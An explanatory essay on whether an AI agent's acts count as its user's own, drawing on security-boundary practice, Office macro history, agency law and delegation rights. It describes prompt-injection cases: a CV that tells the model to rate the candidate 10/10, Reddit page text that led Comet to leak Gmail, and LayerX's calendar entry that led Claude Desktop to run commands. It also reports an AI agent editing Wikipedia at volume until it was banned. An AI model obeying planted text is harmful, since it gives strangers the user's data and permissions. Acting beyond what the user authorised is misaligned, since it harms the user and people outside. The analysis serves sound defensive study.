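# Whether an AI agent's actions should be judged differently from the same actions taken directly by its user

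## How an AI agent runs software for its user

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to choose and carry out steps towards a goal its user has set. A language model by itself only produces text, but with tools it can run programs on the user's computer, log in to websites, send messages and spend money, usually with the user's own permissions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers agents in Claude Desktop, an application for general use, and in Claude Code, which programmers use to write and test software. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent.

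Some people hold that an agent's acts count as the user's own, since she chose the agent, installed its tools and could have done the same things by hand. Others hold that the agent's involvement changes the security risk, the meaning of her consent, or who must answer for harm. Security researchers and Anthropic have disagreed about this in the case of Claude's extensions and its trust dialogs (the single question the tool shows when a user opens a folder). Amazon is suing Perplexity over Comet. Both disputes depend on what happens between the user writing a request and a program running.

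### From a sentence to a running program

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a faulty login module. The application sends the model her request and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the format its inputs must take. One tool runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request to run a named tool with given inputs. Here it names the shell tool and gives `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests, as the input.

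So far nothing has happened on her computer. *How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for developers, explains that the model only emits a request, which the surrounding application carries out. The application takes the tool's name and inputs from the message, starts the program, collects the output, and sends the model the whole conversation again with that output at the end. The model then replies with either another tool call, which repeats the process, or an ordinary answer, which ends it.

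In a worked example from Anthropic, one request leads to five tool calls, and the user need not have named any of them. On the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three of them fail. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of the files and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the repair in plain text.

The model chooses a tool, but the application runs it, so the application can first ask the user for approval (an approval prompt) or refuse the request. The model never receives the tool's code. It receives only the description, the input format and whatever the tool returns, so it chooses a tool based on what the tool's maker wrote about it.

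On an ordinary computer, a program runs under the account of the person who launched it and can open the files and use the network connections available to that account. The operating system applies the same permission checks to an agent's shell commands, whether the user or the model chose them. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Vendors can add limits, such as a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which a program can reach only certain files and addresses. Anthropic offers one for Claude Code. Without it, a command that the user has approved can write anywhere the user's account can.

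Some tools run outside the user's application. Anthropic, for instance, runs web searches on its own servers, and the model may do several searches before the application receives a reply.

### Where the tools and the credentials come from

A vendor cannot write every tool its users might want. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, and most of the tools discussed here use it. In July 2026, the project behind the standard reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

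A program that offers tools in this way is an MCP server. Despite the name, many MCP servers are small programs on the user's own laptop. One might read and write files there, while another might look up her calendar at Google. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application requests a list of tools from each connected server and combines the lists into one for the model. The combined list can therefore include a calendar reader and a program that executes shell commands, written independently by different people, and the model can pass what it got from the first into the second. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and call them without the user naming them. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

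The credentials depend on where the server runs. A local server uses the user's account on the computer. The Model Context Protocol project warns that its file server can do any file operation she could do by hand. She can name the folders it should use, but only the server's own code enforces that limit, and the operating system would let it use others. A remote server runs on another company's machines, where her computer account doesn't apply, so it needs a key or token that represents her there. The project recommends that applications obtain these tokens through OAuth, a widely used standard. She logs in at the service itself, which then issues a token to the application, so the application never learns her password. The token can cover less than her whole account, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it.

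Setting up a local MCP server used to require the user to install developer software and edit configuration files by hand. A Claude Desktop Extension avoids this by packing the server and everything it needs into one file. According to Anthropic, the user downloads the file, double-clicks it and presses "Install". If the extension needs a key for an outside service, the user enters it once. Claude Desktop keeps the key in the operating system's protected store and passes it to the server at launch.

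Model Context Protocol (2025), which took over the desktop extension file format from Anthropic, compared it to the format of browser extensions. Desktop extensions install similarly but have wider access to the computer. A Chrome extension runs inside the browser's sandbox, whereas a desktop extension runs outside any sandbox, as the security company LayerX pointed out in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. LayerX's phrase "full system privileges" overstates this access if it suggests an administrator's powers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* states more precisely that a local server has the same privileges as the application that starts it. For most people, this includes access to every document they own.

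An agentic browser can use a website without an MCP server because it works through the pages that the site already shows to people. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla employee, explains that an ordinary browser engine fetches and displays the pages. Software around the model passes it what is on the page and turns its replies into clicks and typing. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the software sends most of what it picks up from the page to those servers.

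Here the credentials are passwords and cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser so that, after a login, it can recognise later requests as coming from the same customer. An agent needs these credentials to buy something from the user's account, because otherwise the site has no way to connect it with her. If the agent shares her cookies, then for the site "it's basically the user", as Educated Guesswork puts it. The browser attaches the cookie or password to each request, as it does when she clicks, so the model never has to see either.

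### Why outside text can steer an agent

A language model takes its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence includes the user's request and everything the agent reads while carrying it out, such as web pages, emails, files and calendar entries. In Anthropic's loop, a tool's output even comes back in the same type of message as the user's own words.

Educated Guesswork gives the example of a recruiter who uploads a CV and tells a model to rate the candidate. The applicant has written "very highly, like 10/10" at the top of the CV. Because the model receives the instruction and the CV as one continuous text, it reads an order to rate the candidate very highly, and may follow it.

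In prompt injection, an attacker places text in content the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The attacker can hide this text from people in a page or an image. An application can label which parts of the input came from a tool, and vendors train their models to give those parts less authority. But the labels are part of the same input, and the model follows them through a learned tendency that can fail. An ordinary program that checks a password can't be persuaded in this way.

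Injected text may do no more harm in a chatbot than produce an undeserved 10/10 rating, but in an agent it can lead to tool calls. Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated this on Comet. When a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, text on that page led the agent to hand over control of her Perplexity account and leak email from her Gmail. No defence is complete. Claude Code, for example, has a separate model read most web pages and gives the agent that model's answer instead of the page, but Anthropic concedes that no system is immune to every attack.

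### The people around an agent

Five kinds of party recur in these disputes. The first is the user, who sets the goal and owns the account and logins. The second is the vendor, which supplies the agent's application and chooses its model, and so decides which tool calls run without asking the user. Anthropic is the vendor of Claude Desktop, and Perplexity is the vendor of Comet.

The tool maker supplies a program that the agent runs and the description the model uses to select it. The maker can still change the tool after installation because, according to Anthropic, extensions from its directory update automatically by default. Anthropic reviews tools before listing them but says it does not security-audit or manage any MCP server.

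A website operator, such as Amazon, receives the agent's requests through the user's login. The operator has its own terms of use and an interest in who visits, and it had no say in the user's choice of agent. The agent can also harm people who have no dealings with it, such as a colleague whose files are on a shared drive or customers whose records the user's account can open.

An attacker may be a stranger to these people or one of them acting in bad faith. For example, a hotel that wants to sell its suites has a motive to plant text on its booking page aimed at agents sent to find the cheapest room.

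### The same two commands, run four ways

This section compares different ways the same two commands can come to be run. The first command downloads a code repository, which is a collection of source code, from the internet. The second builds it, which means turning the source code into a working program by following a list of steps in a file that came with the repository. The file's author, who may be a stranger, can put any command into it, and the build runs those commands under the account of whoever started it.

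Let the repository, the computer and the user's account be the same throughout. The two commands can then run in these ways:

| | What happens | Who selected the commands | What the user knew of them beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | She types them | The user | Both commands, as she entered them |
| (b) | A script she wrote runs them | The user, when she wrote the script | Both commands, perhaps months earlier |
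| (c) | An agent runs them because she named them | The user | Both commands, as she put them in her request |
| (d) | An agent runs them because she said "take care of it" and a calendar entry contained the steps | The model, following the entry | Possibly nothing |

Case (d) is close to a test that LayerX ran on Claude Desktop. The user herself, a colleague or a stranger could have written the entry.

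If the repository contains malicious code, all four cases end in the same damage. Cases (b) and (c) isolate features that (d) combines. In (b), as in (d), the commands run without the user typing them, but no model is involved. In (c), a model is involved but decides nothing, provided that it runs exactly what she named. (A model can misread even a plain order, so (c) is a slightly less safe stand-in for (a) than a script would be.) Only (d) lets the model choose the commands, based on text that the user may never have read.

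The agent's involvement could matter in two ways. It could make (d) a greater security risk than (a), or it could make someone other than the user responsible for (d). Either can be true without the other. A user who replaces a careful agent with a careless one raises her risk, but that doesn't necessarily mean anyone else shares the blame. A vendor can promise by contract to pay for whatever its agent breaks, but that promise doesn't make the agent more dangerous.

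On one view, the agent is the user's instrument, like the script in (b), so whatever it does with her permissions is as safe or risky as if she had done it herself, and she is responsible for it. On the other view, the agent's involvement can change the risk, what she consented to, or who is responsible, because something other than the user chose the action, possibly at the prompting of someone she never meant to obey.

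## The argument that equal permissions mean equal risk

The security case for judging an agent's acts as the user's own is that the agent acts with the user's permissions. Anthropic made this case in response to LayerX's calendar attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company said that Claude Desktop's tools operate "within the user's own environment", with access "based on the user's permissions", and that the attack fell outside its threat model (a vendor's statement of which attacks its product should withstand).

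In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The programs that an agent starts run under the user's account, so they can do nothing that she could not do herself.
2. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone cross a security boundary.
3. Nobody crosses a security boundary when a program uses only the permissions that the user already has.
4. Therefore, the agent adds no vulnerability.

The further conclusion that the agent's actions are as safe as the user's own follows only if there can be no new risk without a new vulnerability.

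A security boundary is a line in a system that nobody should be able to cross without permission. Microsoft's published criteria for Windows describe it as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust. One such boundary is meant to stop a user from reading or changing another user's data on the same computer without authorisation. If a severe enough flaw lets them do so, Microsoft intends to issue a security update. The company does not treat the separation between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system, as a security boundary, because an administrator can switch off the protections anyway.

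### Why security teams need such a rule

Security teams receive many reports of attacks that give the attacker no new abilities. Raymond Chen, a longtime Windows engineer at Microsoft, has collected examples on his blog. *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Chen, 2007) describes a claim that a hostile program could misuse a mouse setting to drag the pointer around the screen. But any program can move the pointer with one ordinary command, so an attacker who already has a program running doesn't need the setting.

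*Clicking past the warning that you are about to cross the airtight hatchway* (Chen, 2022) discusses a developer tool that loads files of startup commands. Before loading one, the tool warns that the file can run any program and asks the user to confirm. Several people reported that a carefully malformed file could crash the tool and perhaps let an attacker run code. Chen answered that an attacker could simply write the command he wanted into the file.

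The way to sort such reports is to ask what an attacker can do with the issue that he couldn't do without it. In another exchange on Microsoft's developer blog, the person who had reported the problem was asked this and did not know. Chen (2026) says these reports are so common that he wrote the same post twice without noticing.

Without such a rule, a security team would have to treat every shell as a flaw, since a shell exists to run whatever commands its user enters. It would also have to treat scripts as flaws because they can delete the user's files, and installers because they put new programs on the user's disk. No patch could remove the danger without also removing the software's intended function. Researchers can also learn from a published rule which reports will lead to a security update before they submit them, which is one of the reasons Microsoft (2018) gives for having one.

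Researchers do not always agree with a vendor about what counts as a security boundary. In 2024, the security company Fortra reported a way to go from an administrator's account to system-level control of Windows. Microsoft told Dark Reading that the method used "an intended permission or privilege" and so did not cross a security boundary. Fortra disagreed, and the issue is listed in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities.

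Still, the rule is right for many agent actions. If a user names two commands and the agent runs exactly those, the shell is no more defective than if she had typed them herself. A report that Claude can delete her files when she asks it to would be like the report about the mouse pointer.

### Whose permissions the attacker gains

Premise 1, that the agent's programs can do only what the user could do, is mostly true for tools on her own computer, because the operating system enforces it. Everyone would agree that a bug letting the agent exceed her account's permissions was a vulnerability. But "could" here refers only to permission. An agent can search ten years of her email in minutes and carry out steps that she is allowed to take but wouldn't know how to.

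The definition in premise 2 is more open to dispute. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, an older guide, ties vulnerabilities to what a vendor promises about a product's security when people use it properly. Microsoft's current criteria for Windows treat a component as a boundary only if the company has named it as one. Under that approach, a vendor could avoid having vulnerabilities by promising very little.

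The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, use a wider definition. It includes conditions that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". A user might reasonably expect that no calendar entry can start programs on her computer, even if no vendor promised this. That expectation could count as an implicit policy.

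The same rules also give the vendor some support, because they say that an organisation that assigns catalogue numbers should not count well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the default settings as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that LayerX's attack needs a user who has deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. If so, the argument depends on the user having accepted the risk as well as on permissions.

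The argument's most serious problem is that premise 3 considers only the user's permissions and not the attacker's. Chen (2006) himself points out that a hacker on the internet who gets code to run on someone's computer has raised his privileges, since he could not run any code there before. Security researcher Tavis Ormandy (2022) draws the same distinction in a mailing-list reply, observing that nobody disputes that you can "attack" yourself, and that the question of privileges arises when you attack other users.

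Chen's sorting question has a clear answer in the calendar case. Without the agent, a stranger can put text on the user's calendar. With an agent that follows the text, the stranger can also run commands under her account, even though her own permissions haven't changed.

Defenders can answer that a stranger also gains a user's permissions when he persuades her to run his program, and Microsoft does not treat that as a flaw in Windows. The comparison works only if fooling the agent is equivalent to fooling the user. In LayerX's test, the stranger fooled the agent, which was part of the product, and the user need not have believed anything false about the calendar entry or even have read it.

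Vendors have sometimes treated such cases as vulnerabilities in their own assistants. Microsoft patched a chain of flaws in Copilot (CVE-2026-24301) after the security company Varonis showed that malicious links could lead it to leak sensitive data, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about itself*.

### The same permissions with different chances of harm

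Even if the agent adds no vulnerability in the vendor's sense, it could still add risk. Microsoft makes this distinction for ordinary software in its older guide, where malware, badly configured systems and passwords on sticky notes all increase the risk to a system, but none is a vulnerability as its security team defines the term. The team's definition identifies problems that a developer did not intend and should fix, and does not measure how likely a user is to come to harm.

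Permissions limit how bad the worst outcome can be but don't determine how often it happens. An example with invented numbers shows how much that frequency can differ under the same permissions.

Suppose that a user's computer receives 50 outside documents a day, and that 1 in 10,000 contains hostile instructions. She receives 50 × 365 ÷ 10,000, or about 1.8, hostile documents a year. Her yearly chance of harm is roughly 1.8 multiplied by the share of hostile documents whose instructions are followed by the user or agent reading them. Suppose also that each successful attack costs her $100,000, the most damage anyone can do with her permissions.

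| | Reader who acts on 1 in 10,000 hostile documents | Reader who acts on 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of harm | about 0.00018 | about 0.018 |
| Average yearly loss | about $18 | about $1,800 |
| Expected incidents a year among 1,000 such users | about 0.2 | about 18 |

Both readers have the same permissions, and the worst outcome is the same for both, but the second is a hundred times as dangerous to the user. At a company with 1,000 employees, the first kind of reader would cause an incident about once every five years, and the second would cause one every three weeks.

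The example leaves open which reader is the human. If employees open hostile attachments more often than an agent follows hostile text, handing the reading to the agent makes the company safer. Checking this for a real agent requires comparing its measured rate of prompt injection with the rate of human mistakes. The number of documents also matters. A user may let an agent read ten times as much as she would read herself, and at the same risk per document, her yearly chance of harm would be about ten times as high.

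Defenders could object that every convenient tool changes the odds of harm. Fast and slow cars are both legal to drive, and a vendor can't fix every feature that careless people might misuse. This is a fair point about which vulnerability reports deserve a patch, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to connect an agent to her calendar and shell, because she needs to know the odds.

Giving the careless reader fewer permissions than the user has would also reduce the danger. In this example, if the reader could reach only files worth $1,000, the average yearly loss would fall back to about $18.

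### Boundaries inside one user's authority

Web browsers already do this. Microsoft's list of boundaries includes the same-origin policy, which browsers enforce to keep websites apart. Under this policy, a script on one site's page cannot read what another site has sent to the same browser unless the other site allows it.

Suppose a user has her bank open in one tab and a recipe blog in another, in the same browser and under the same computer account. She could copy her balance into the blog's comment box by hand, but a script on the blog can't read it. If a flaw let the script read the balance, the script would only be doing what she could do herself, yet Microsoft would still count the flaw as a breach of a security boundary. So premise 3 is false as a general claim. An attacker can cross a security boundary without exceeding the user's own permissions, if someone has defined a boundary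 there.

An agentic browser partly undoes this separation. The policy restricts scripts but not the user's own reading and typing, which the agent imitates. An agent that can see both tabs can therefore copy the balance from one to the other. In Brave's demonstration on Comet, the agent could read the user's Gmail, which no script from Reddit could have done.

Sandboxes similarly limit what programs can access. According to Microsoft's list, a program inside a Windows app sandbox must not access code or data outside it unless the sandbox allows it, even though the user can open those files. Chrome extensions run in a sandbox, unlike Claude Desktop Extensions.

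Anthropic makes a similar distinction in Claude Code's optional sandbox. In the mode where the user approves actions herself, the agent's file tools must also ask before reading or writing outside the project folder. Anthropic calls this folder limit a boundary, but explains that it only prompts the user for approval.

Unlike browser makers, who promised to keep websites apart, Anthropic never promised to keep a calendar apart from a shell in Claude Desktop. It therefore broke no promise by leaving out that boundary, but the omission was a design choice and can be criticised for the risk it leaves.

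### What Microsoft changed about Office macros

Microsoft faced a similar choice over macros, small programs stored inside Office documents that run with the permissions of whoever opens the document. In *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*, Ducklin (2022) recounts that in the 1990s some macros ran as soon as a user looked at a document, so almost anyone could write a virus. Security companies asked Microsoft for years to let people leave macros out or turn them off. Microsoft refused, arguing that customers and reviewers judge software by what it does when they first install it.

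The company later added a warning. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes settings under which a document opened with its macros switched off and a bar showed an "Enable content" button. Clicking it ran the macros and marked the file as trusted, so they could run again later. By the equal-permissions argument, nothing was wrong with this, because the user had opened the file, seen the warning and clicked the button, and the macros could do only what she could do.

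Criminals concentrated on getting users to click. Ducklin describes documents with instructions on which button to press, often with an arrow pointing to it and a believable reason for pressing it.

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove the button that enables macros in files from the internet. Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to these files. Someone who opens a labelled file now sees a banner without the button. To run the macros, she has to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock", or move the file to a location she has marked as trusted. Microsoft released the change to preview users in April 2022, withdrew it, then resumed it and brought it to the main release in late July. Business customers on the slowest schedule got it in January 2023. According to Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again*, the wait for this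 default lasted more than twenty years.

Microsoft cited people's behavior as its reason. Kellie Eickmeyer of Microsoft, quoted by Thurrott, said that attackers send macros to people "who unknowingly enable them", and that the results include malware and stolen data. A macro that runs today has the same permissions as before, and Microsoft changed only how likely a hostile one is to run.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The security company counted only campaigns that its own researchers had analysed. The fall came before the main release, so attackers were probably responding to Microsoft's announcements. Campaigns with shortcut files and container files (archives and disk images) rose by nearly 175%. A document inside such a container could escape the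 internet label. The figures show that attackers changed their methods, but not that they infected fewer people.

Defenders of the equal-permissions argument can argue that the new default is a product improvement and does not show that the old behaviour was a flaw. Microsoft's practice supports them. Its criteria allow for changes in later versions of Windows that do not qualify as security fixes, and it does not promise a patch when someone gets around the Mark of the Web. The older guide also does not count weaknesses that a developer chose as vulnerabilities. Under that guide, a deliberately short encryption key is not a vulnerability, even if it is too weak for some purposes, but discarding half of a long key by mistake is. Chen published his defence of the developer tool, with its warning and its "OK" button, in October 2022, while Microsoft was still rolling out the change to Office.

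The CVE Program's rules, in force since August 2026, are less favourable to this reply. They direct the organisations that assign catalogue numbers to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly where the settings lead to surprising behaviour or let an attacker exploit the product directly. These organisations may make an exception for defaults that are consistently documented and widely known. The old macro bar could plausibly qualify, because Office users had known it for years. An agent that runs commands from a calendar entry has a weaker claim if its users don't expect calendar entries to do that.

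The defenders may therefore be right that the old macro default was never a vulnerability. Microsoft still judged it too dangerous to keep, even though macros' permissions had not changed. A user choosing an agent has the same reason to look beyond its permissions.

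## Delegation and how far an agent's authority reaches

An agent's permissions usually let its programs do much more than the user has authorised. A programmer who asks Claude Code to fix her login module gives it access to every file in her account, but she hasn't asked it to reorganise her tax records. The set of acts that a delegation covers is its scope of authority. Long before computers existed, lawyers worked out how to measure that scope for people who act on behalf of others.

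### Using a tool, delegating and impersonating

Someone using a tool decides what to do, and the tool carries it out, as when a calculator adds the numbers its owner typed. Someone who delegates gives another party authority to decide certain things for her, within limits, and others can still tell the two apart. A lawyer who negotiates the sale of her house, for example, writes in his own name and says whom he represents. Impersonation means acting with someone's credentials so that others cannot tell the two apart. A friend who logs in with her password and orders groceries impersonates her in this sense, even if she asked him to.

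Delegation differs from tool use in who chooses the steps, and from impersonation in what outsiders can see. An agent can therefore act for its user by delegation and impersonate her at the same time. When Comet shops on Amazon with a user's cookies, she has delegated the choice of steps, but Amazon's servers receive requests that look like her own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes this as common. Services often log an agent's request just as they would the user's, so nobody can tell from the record later which of them made it.

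In (c), one of the four ways to run the same two commands, the user names both commands, which is close to tool use. In (d), she says "take care of it" and the model takes the steps from a calendar entry, so she has delegated the choice of commands.

### Express, implied and apparent authority

American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Lawyers call the second person an agent, but this section uses "representative" to avoid confusion with software agents.

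A representative has actual authority to take an action when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to take it. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, divides this into express authority, which covers what she directed, and implied authority, which covers whatever is necessary or incidental to it. A driver told to take a package across the country may buy petrol on her behalf, even if she never mentioned it. His authority extends only as far as a reasonable person in his position would understand it to, given the circumstances he knows about. In a 2018 case, a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that he had no authority to do so.

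Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that someone may act for the principal. DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes a 2006 case in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. A man named Arillotta wrote to the railway company CSX from an e-mail address at Recovery Express, a firm whose office he shared but where he held no position. He bought some disused railcars, took them apart and hauled them away, and his cheque for about $116,000 bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost. By giving him an address, the firm had shown that it had some connection with him, but not that he was allowed to buy anything on its behalf. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a night watchman with a company address could commit the company to the same contracts as its president.

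Apparent authority can also override limits that a principal sets in private. In another of DeMott's cases, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company sent a man to hire singers for recitals, on the condition that their pay depend on ticket income. He promised them ordinary fees instead. The singers did not know about the condition, and such fees were standard in the trade, so the company had to honour the promise.

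Ratification is approval given after the act. If someone acts for another person without authority, and that person later approves the act knowing the important facts, the law treats it as though they had authorised it beforehand.

### Why a computer program is not an agent in law

None of these rules applies directly to Claude or Comet, because only a person can be an agent in law. Companies and governments count as persons because they can hold rights and owe duties, which a program cannot do. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on the subject, excludes programs even when they serve as intermediaries. According to DeMott, the law treats a program that makes transactions by itself as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. US legislation on electronic transactions treats programs the same way, although it uses the term "electronic agent".

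This has a practical effect on the user. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who went off on a "frolic", an errand of his own. DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program is comparable, even if it fails in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw. The law of agency therefore gives some support to those who would judge an agent's acts as the user's own. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, observes that even with human representatives, the law lets people act through others without escaping the consequences. (Who pays for harm also depends on other areas of law.)

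The fax machine is a weak comparison in one respect, though, because it never chooses whom to send a fax to. DeMott was writing around 2006 about programs that traded within fixed constraints, and Powell expects truly autonomous systems to test the rule. But the rule depends on legal personhood, and a program that chooses its own steps still can't own property or be sued.

The kinds of authority can still be a useful measure. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that AI agents are software and advise against applying the law of agency to them directly. They treat that law as a specification of harms that engineers can use technical means to avoid. One can similarly ask whether a human assistant given the same words would have had authority to do what the agent did.

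### Does "take care of it" cover building unknown code?

The two cases come out as follows:

| | (c) She named both commands | (d) "Take care of it", with the steps in a calendar entry |
|---|---|---|
| Express authority | Yes, for both commands | Only to deal with the entry |
| Implied authority | Yes, for minor steps the commands need, such as creating a folder | Depends on who wrote the entry |
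| Apparent authority | Makes no difference | None for the writer of a hostile entry, who knows that she authorised nothing |
| Ratification | Not needed | Possible, if she learns what ran and approves of it |

Even in (c), the authority has a limit. An assistant who opened the build file and saw that it would erase her documents could not reasonably think she still wanted it run.

The argument for implied authority in (d) is that the user herself pointed the agent to the calendar, so the entry is the best available evidence of what "it" meant, and if the entry lists a download and a build, those are the necessary steps. This is convincing if she wrote the entry. A human assistant who found her note "Tuesday: download the new version and build it" would be right to follow it.

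The claim that an agent acted on its user's authority is much less convincing if a stranger wrote the instruction it followed. An assistant told to deal with his employer's post may pay the electricity bill and decline an invitation. He has no authority to plug an enclosed device into the office network because a letter from an unknown sender tells him to, since being asked to handle letters does not mean being asked to obey whoever writes them. The American Law Institute's rules require a representative to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". A colleague who regularly assigns the employer tasks through her calendar might be such a person if she has told her assistant so, but someone who merely knows her e-mail address and sends a calendar invitation is not.

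Whether the same four words authorise the build therefore depends on who wrote the entry, even though the agent's permissions stay the same. An agent that can't tell who wrote it is like an assistant with an unsigned note asking him to run an unknown program on his employer's computer. A reasonable assistant would ask his employer first.

If the agent reports only "Done", and the user thanks it, she hasn't ratified the build, because she doesn't know that there was one.

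### The argument that an agent inherits its user's entitlements

A website operator has a different concern. It wants to know whether it must accept the agent at all. Those who say it must can argue like this:

1. The user is entitled to use the service.
2. Someone who is entitled to do something may have another do it for her.
3. The agent acts for her, within the limits she has set and the limits that apply to her.
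4. Therefore, the agent's use of the service is her own use, and no separate claim to access.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, compare an AI agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient too ill to make them. The relative exercises the patient's authority and claims none of his own, so refusing to hear him amounts to refusing the patient. They also compare the agent to a web browser. A website's treatment of a customer shouldn't depend on which browser she uses, and in their view it shouldn't depend on whether she uses an agent either.

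Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, describe the right as a choice of "mode". The user already has an account and may buy things with it, so the dispute is over whether she must do so by hand. They define a delegation right as one that she can revoke, that keeps the account in her name, and that never extends beyond what she could do herself.

An obvious objection to premise 2 is that services often forbid customers to lend their accounts, and if a film service may turn away a customer's brother, it should be able to turn away her agent too. Pattison and colleagues reply that the brother gets films he would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an agent gets nothing for itself and would never have been a customer. This is true of the program, but its vendor does benefit, since it charges for subscriptions and may learn from what the agent sees. Pattison and colleagues answer part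 of this by treating an agent that also collects training data for its vendor as acting outside its authority, but the vendor still has an ordinary commercial interest in standing between a shop and its customers.

The two comparisons also lead to different arguments. If the agent is like a browser, premise 2 is unnecessary, since nobody delegates anything to a browser. If it is like the relative, the service can ask who he is and whether he may do this for her, as it would about any representative.

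### Entitlements that are personal

Some acts cannot be delegated. Under the American Law Institute's rule, a representative who performs such an act has not performed it for the principal.

An examination is the clearest example of something a person may do but not delegate. It tests what the candidate knows, and an agent's answers don't show that. A professional licence is similar. A doctor may prescribe drugs because an authority has checked her training and judgement, and she can't pass that permission to an agent by handing over her login. She could let an agent draft a prescription that she then reads and signs, because the judgement would still be hers.

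Whether a person can delegate a vote depends on what the vote is for and what the rules allow. Most voters in a national election must mark their own ballots, partly so that nobody can buy or dictate their choice. A shareholder, however, can appoint a proxy to vote her shares, and the Restatement has rules for such proxies.

Premise 2 is thus false in general. Its defenders can qualify it with "ordinarily", as Pattison and colleagues do, and the qualified premise holds for most online errands. A shop, for example, sells a kettle on the same terms whether the user or her agent places the order. Pattison and colleagues also accept that a service may block conduct that would be unlawful for the user herself, including the unlicensed practice of a profession.

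Pattison and colleagues make a further exception for places meant for people, such as support groups. In March 2026 an agent built on Claude, under the name TomWikiAssist, began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteer reviewers noticed, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Nearly anyone may edit Wikipedia, so on a simple reading of the argument the agent's owner was entitled to send it. But Wikipedia depends on volunteers to check what others write, and a few hundred such agents could produce more than the volunteers can read. Pattison and colleagues regard the ban as compatible with their principles.

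### Entitlements that assume human pace

The Wikipedia case also raises a problem with premise 3, because each of an agent's acts can be within the user's limits while the total is far more than she could do by hand.

Suppose 10,000 fans want 1,000 concert tickets. The seller allows one ticket per fan and serves the online queue in random order. With one place each, every fan has a 10% chance. Now one fan sends a hundred agents, each of which takes a place. She is almost certain to get a ticket, although none of her agents has done anything she couldn't do herself. If every fan does the same, each has a 10% chance again, and the seller has to run a queue with a million places.

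A seller had no reason to write "one place per person" into its terms when nobody could stand in a hundred places in a queue at once. Human slowness already limited how many places each buyer could take. An agent that obeys only the written limits removes this unwritten one without breaking the seller's terms.

It is unclear how much traffic agents generate. Pattison and colleagues report hearing from platforms that an agent can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person for a single request. They also cite figures from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, suggesting that in 2025 programs gathering training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users. Much of the load that operators complain about therefore comes from programs that do not act for a user, which the inheritance argument does not cover.

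For the rest, they propose that a service may restrict agents only in proportion to a concrete risk. The restriction must serve its aim, there must be no milder alternative, and it must not do more harm than good. Under this test, the ticket seller could not ban agents if limiting each account to one place would work. If fans responded by opening a hundred accounts each, the seller could justify checking identities. Server costs, fraud and other people's privacy can be good reasons for a restriction. Protecting the service's own agent from competition is not a good reason, and protecting advertising income probably isn't either, since the law already lets people use ad blockers.

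Zhang and Xu reach a similar compromise through an economic model. If the platform decides whether an agent may use its site, it can wait until users and agent makers have invested in working with the site, then block them or demand a share of the gains. Users and agent makers expect this and invest too little. If the user decides, agent makers spend too little on safety, because the platform and other people bear part of the cost of failures. Under Zhang and Xu's third option, an agent that meets set standards gets protected access, and the platform may refuse any other. Much would depend on who sets these standards, which would include proof of the user's authorisation and compliance with limits on how often the agent sends requests. This option does best in their simulations for some chosen parameter values, but they do not estimate the gains in any actual dispute.

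Both replies abandon the original conclusion that an agent inherits its user's entitlement outright. The agent instead gets a presumption in its favour, which a service can overcome with a good reason. This position is more defensible, but it makes the agent's involvement relevant, because the service may ask for proof and impose limits that it has never needed for people. The courts are still deciding what the law currently requires of operators.

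### Recording a delegation in an access token

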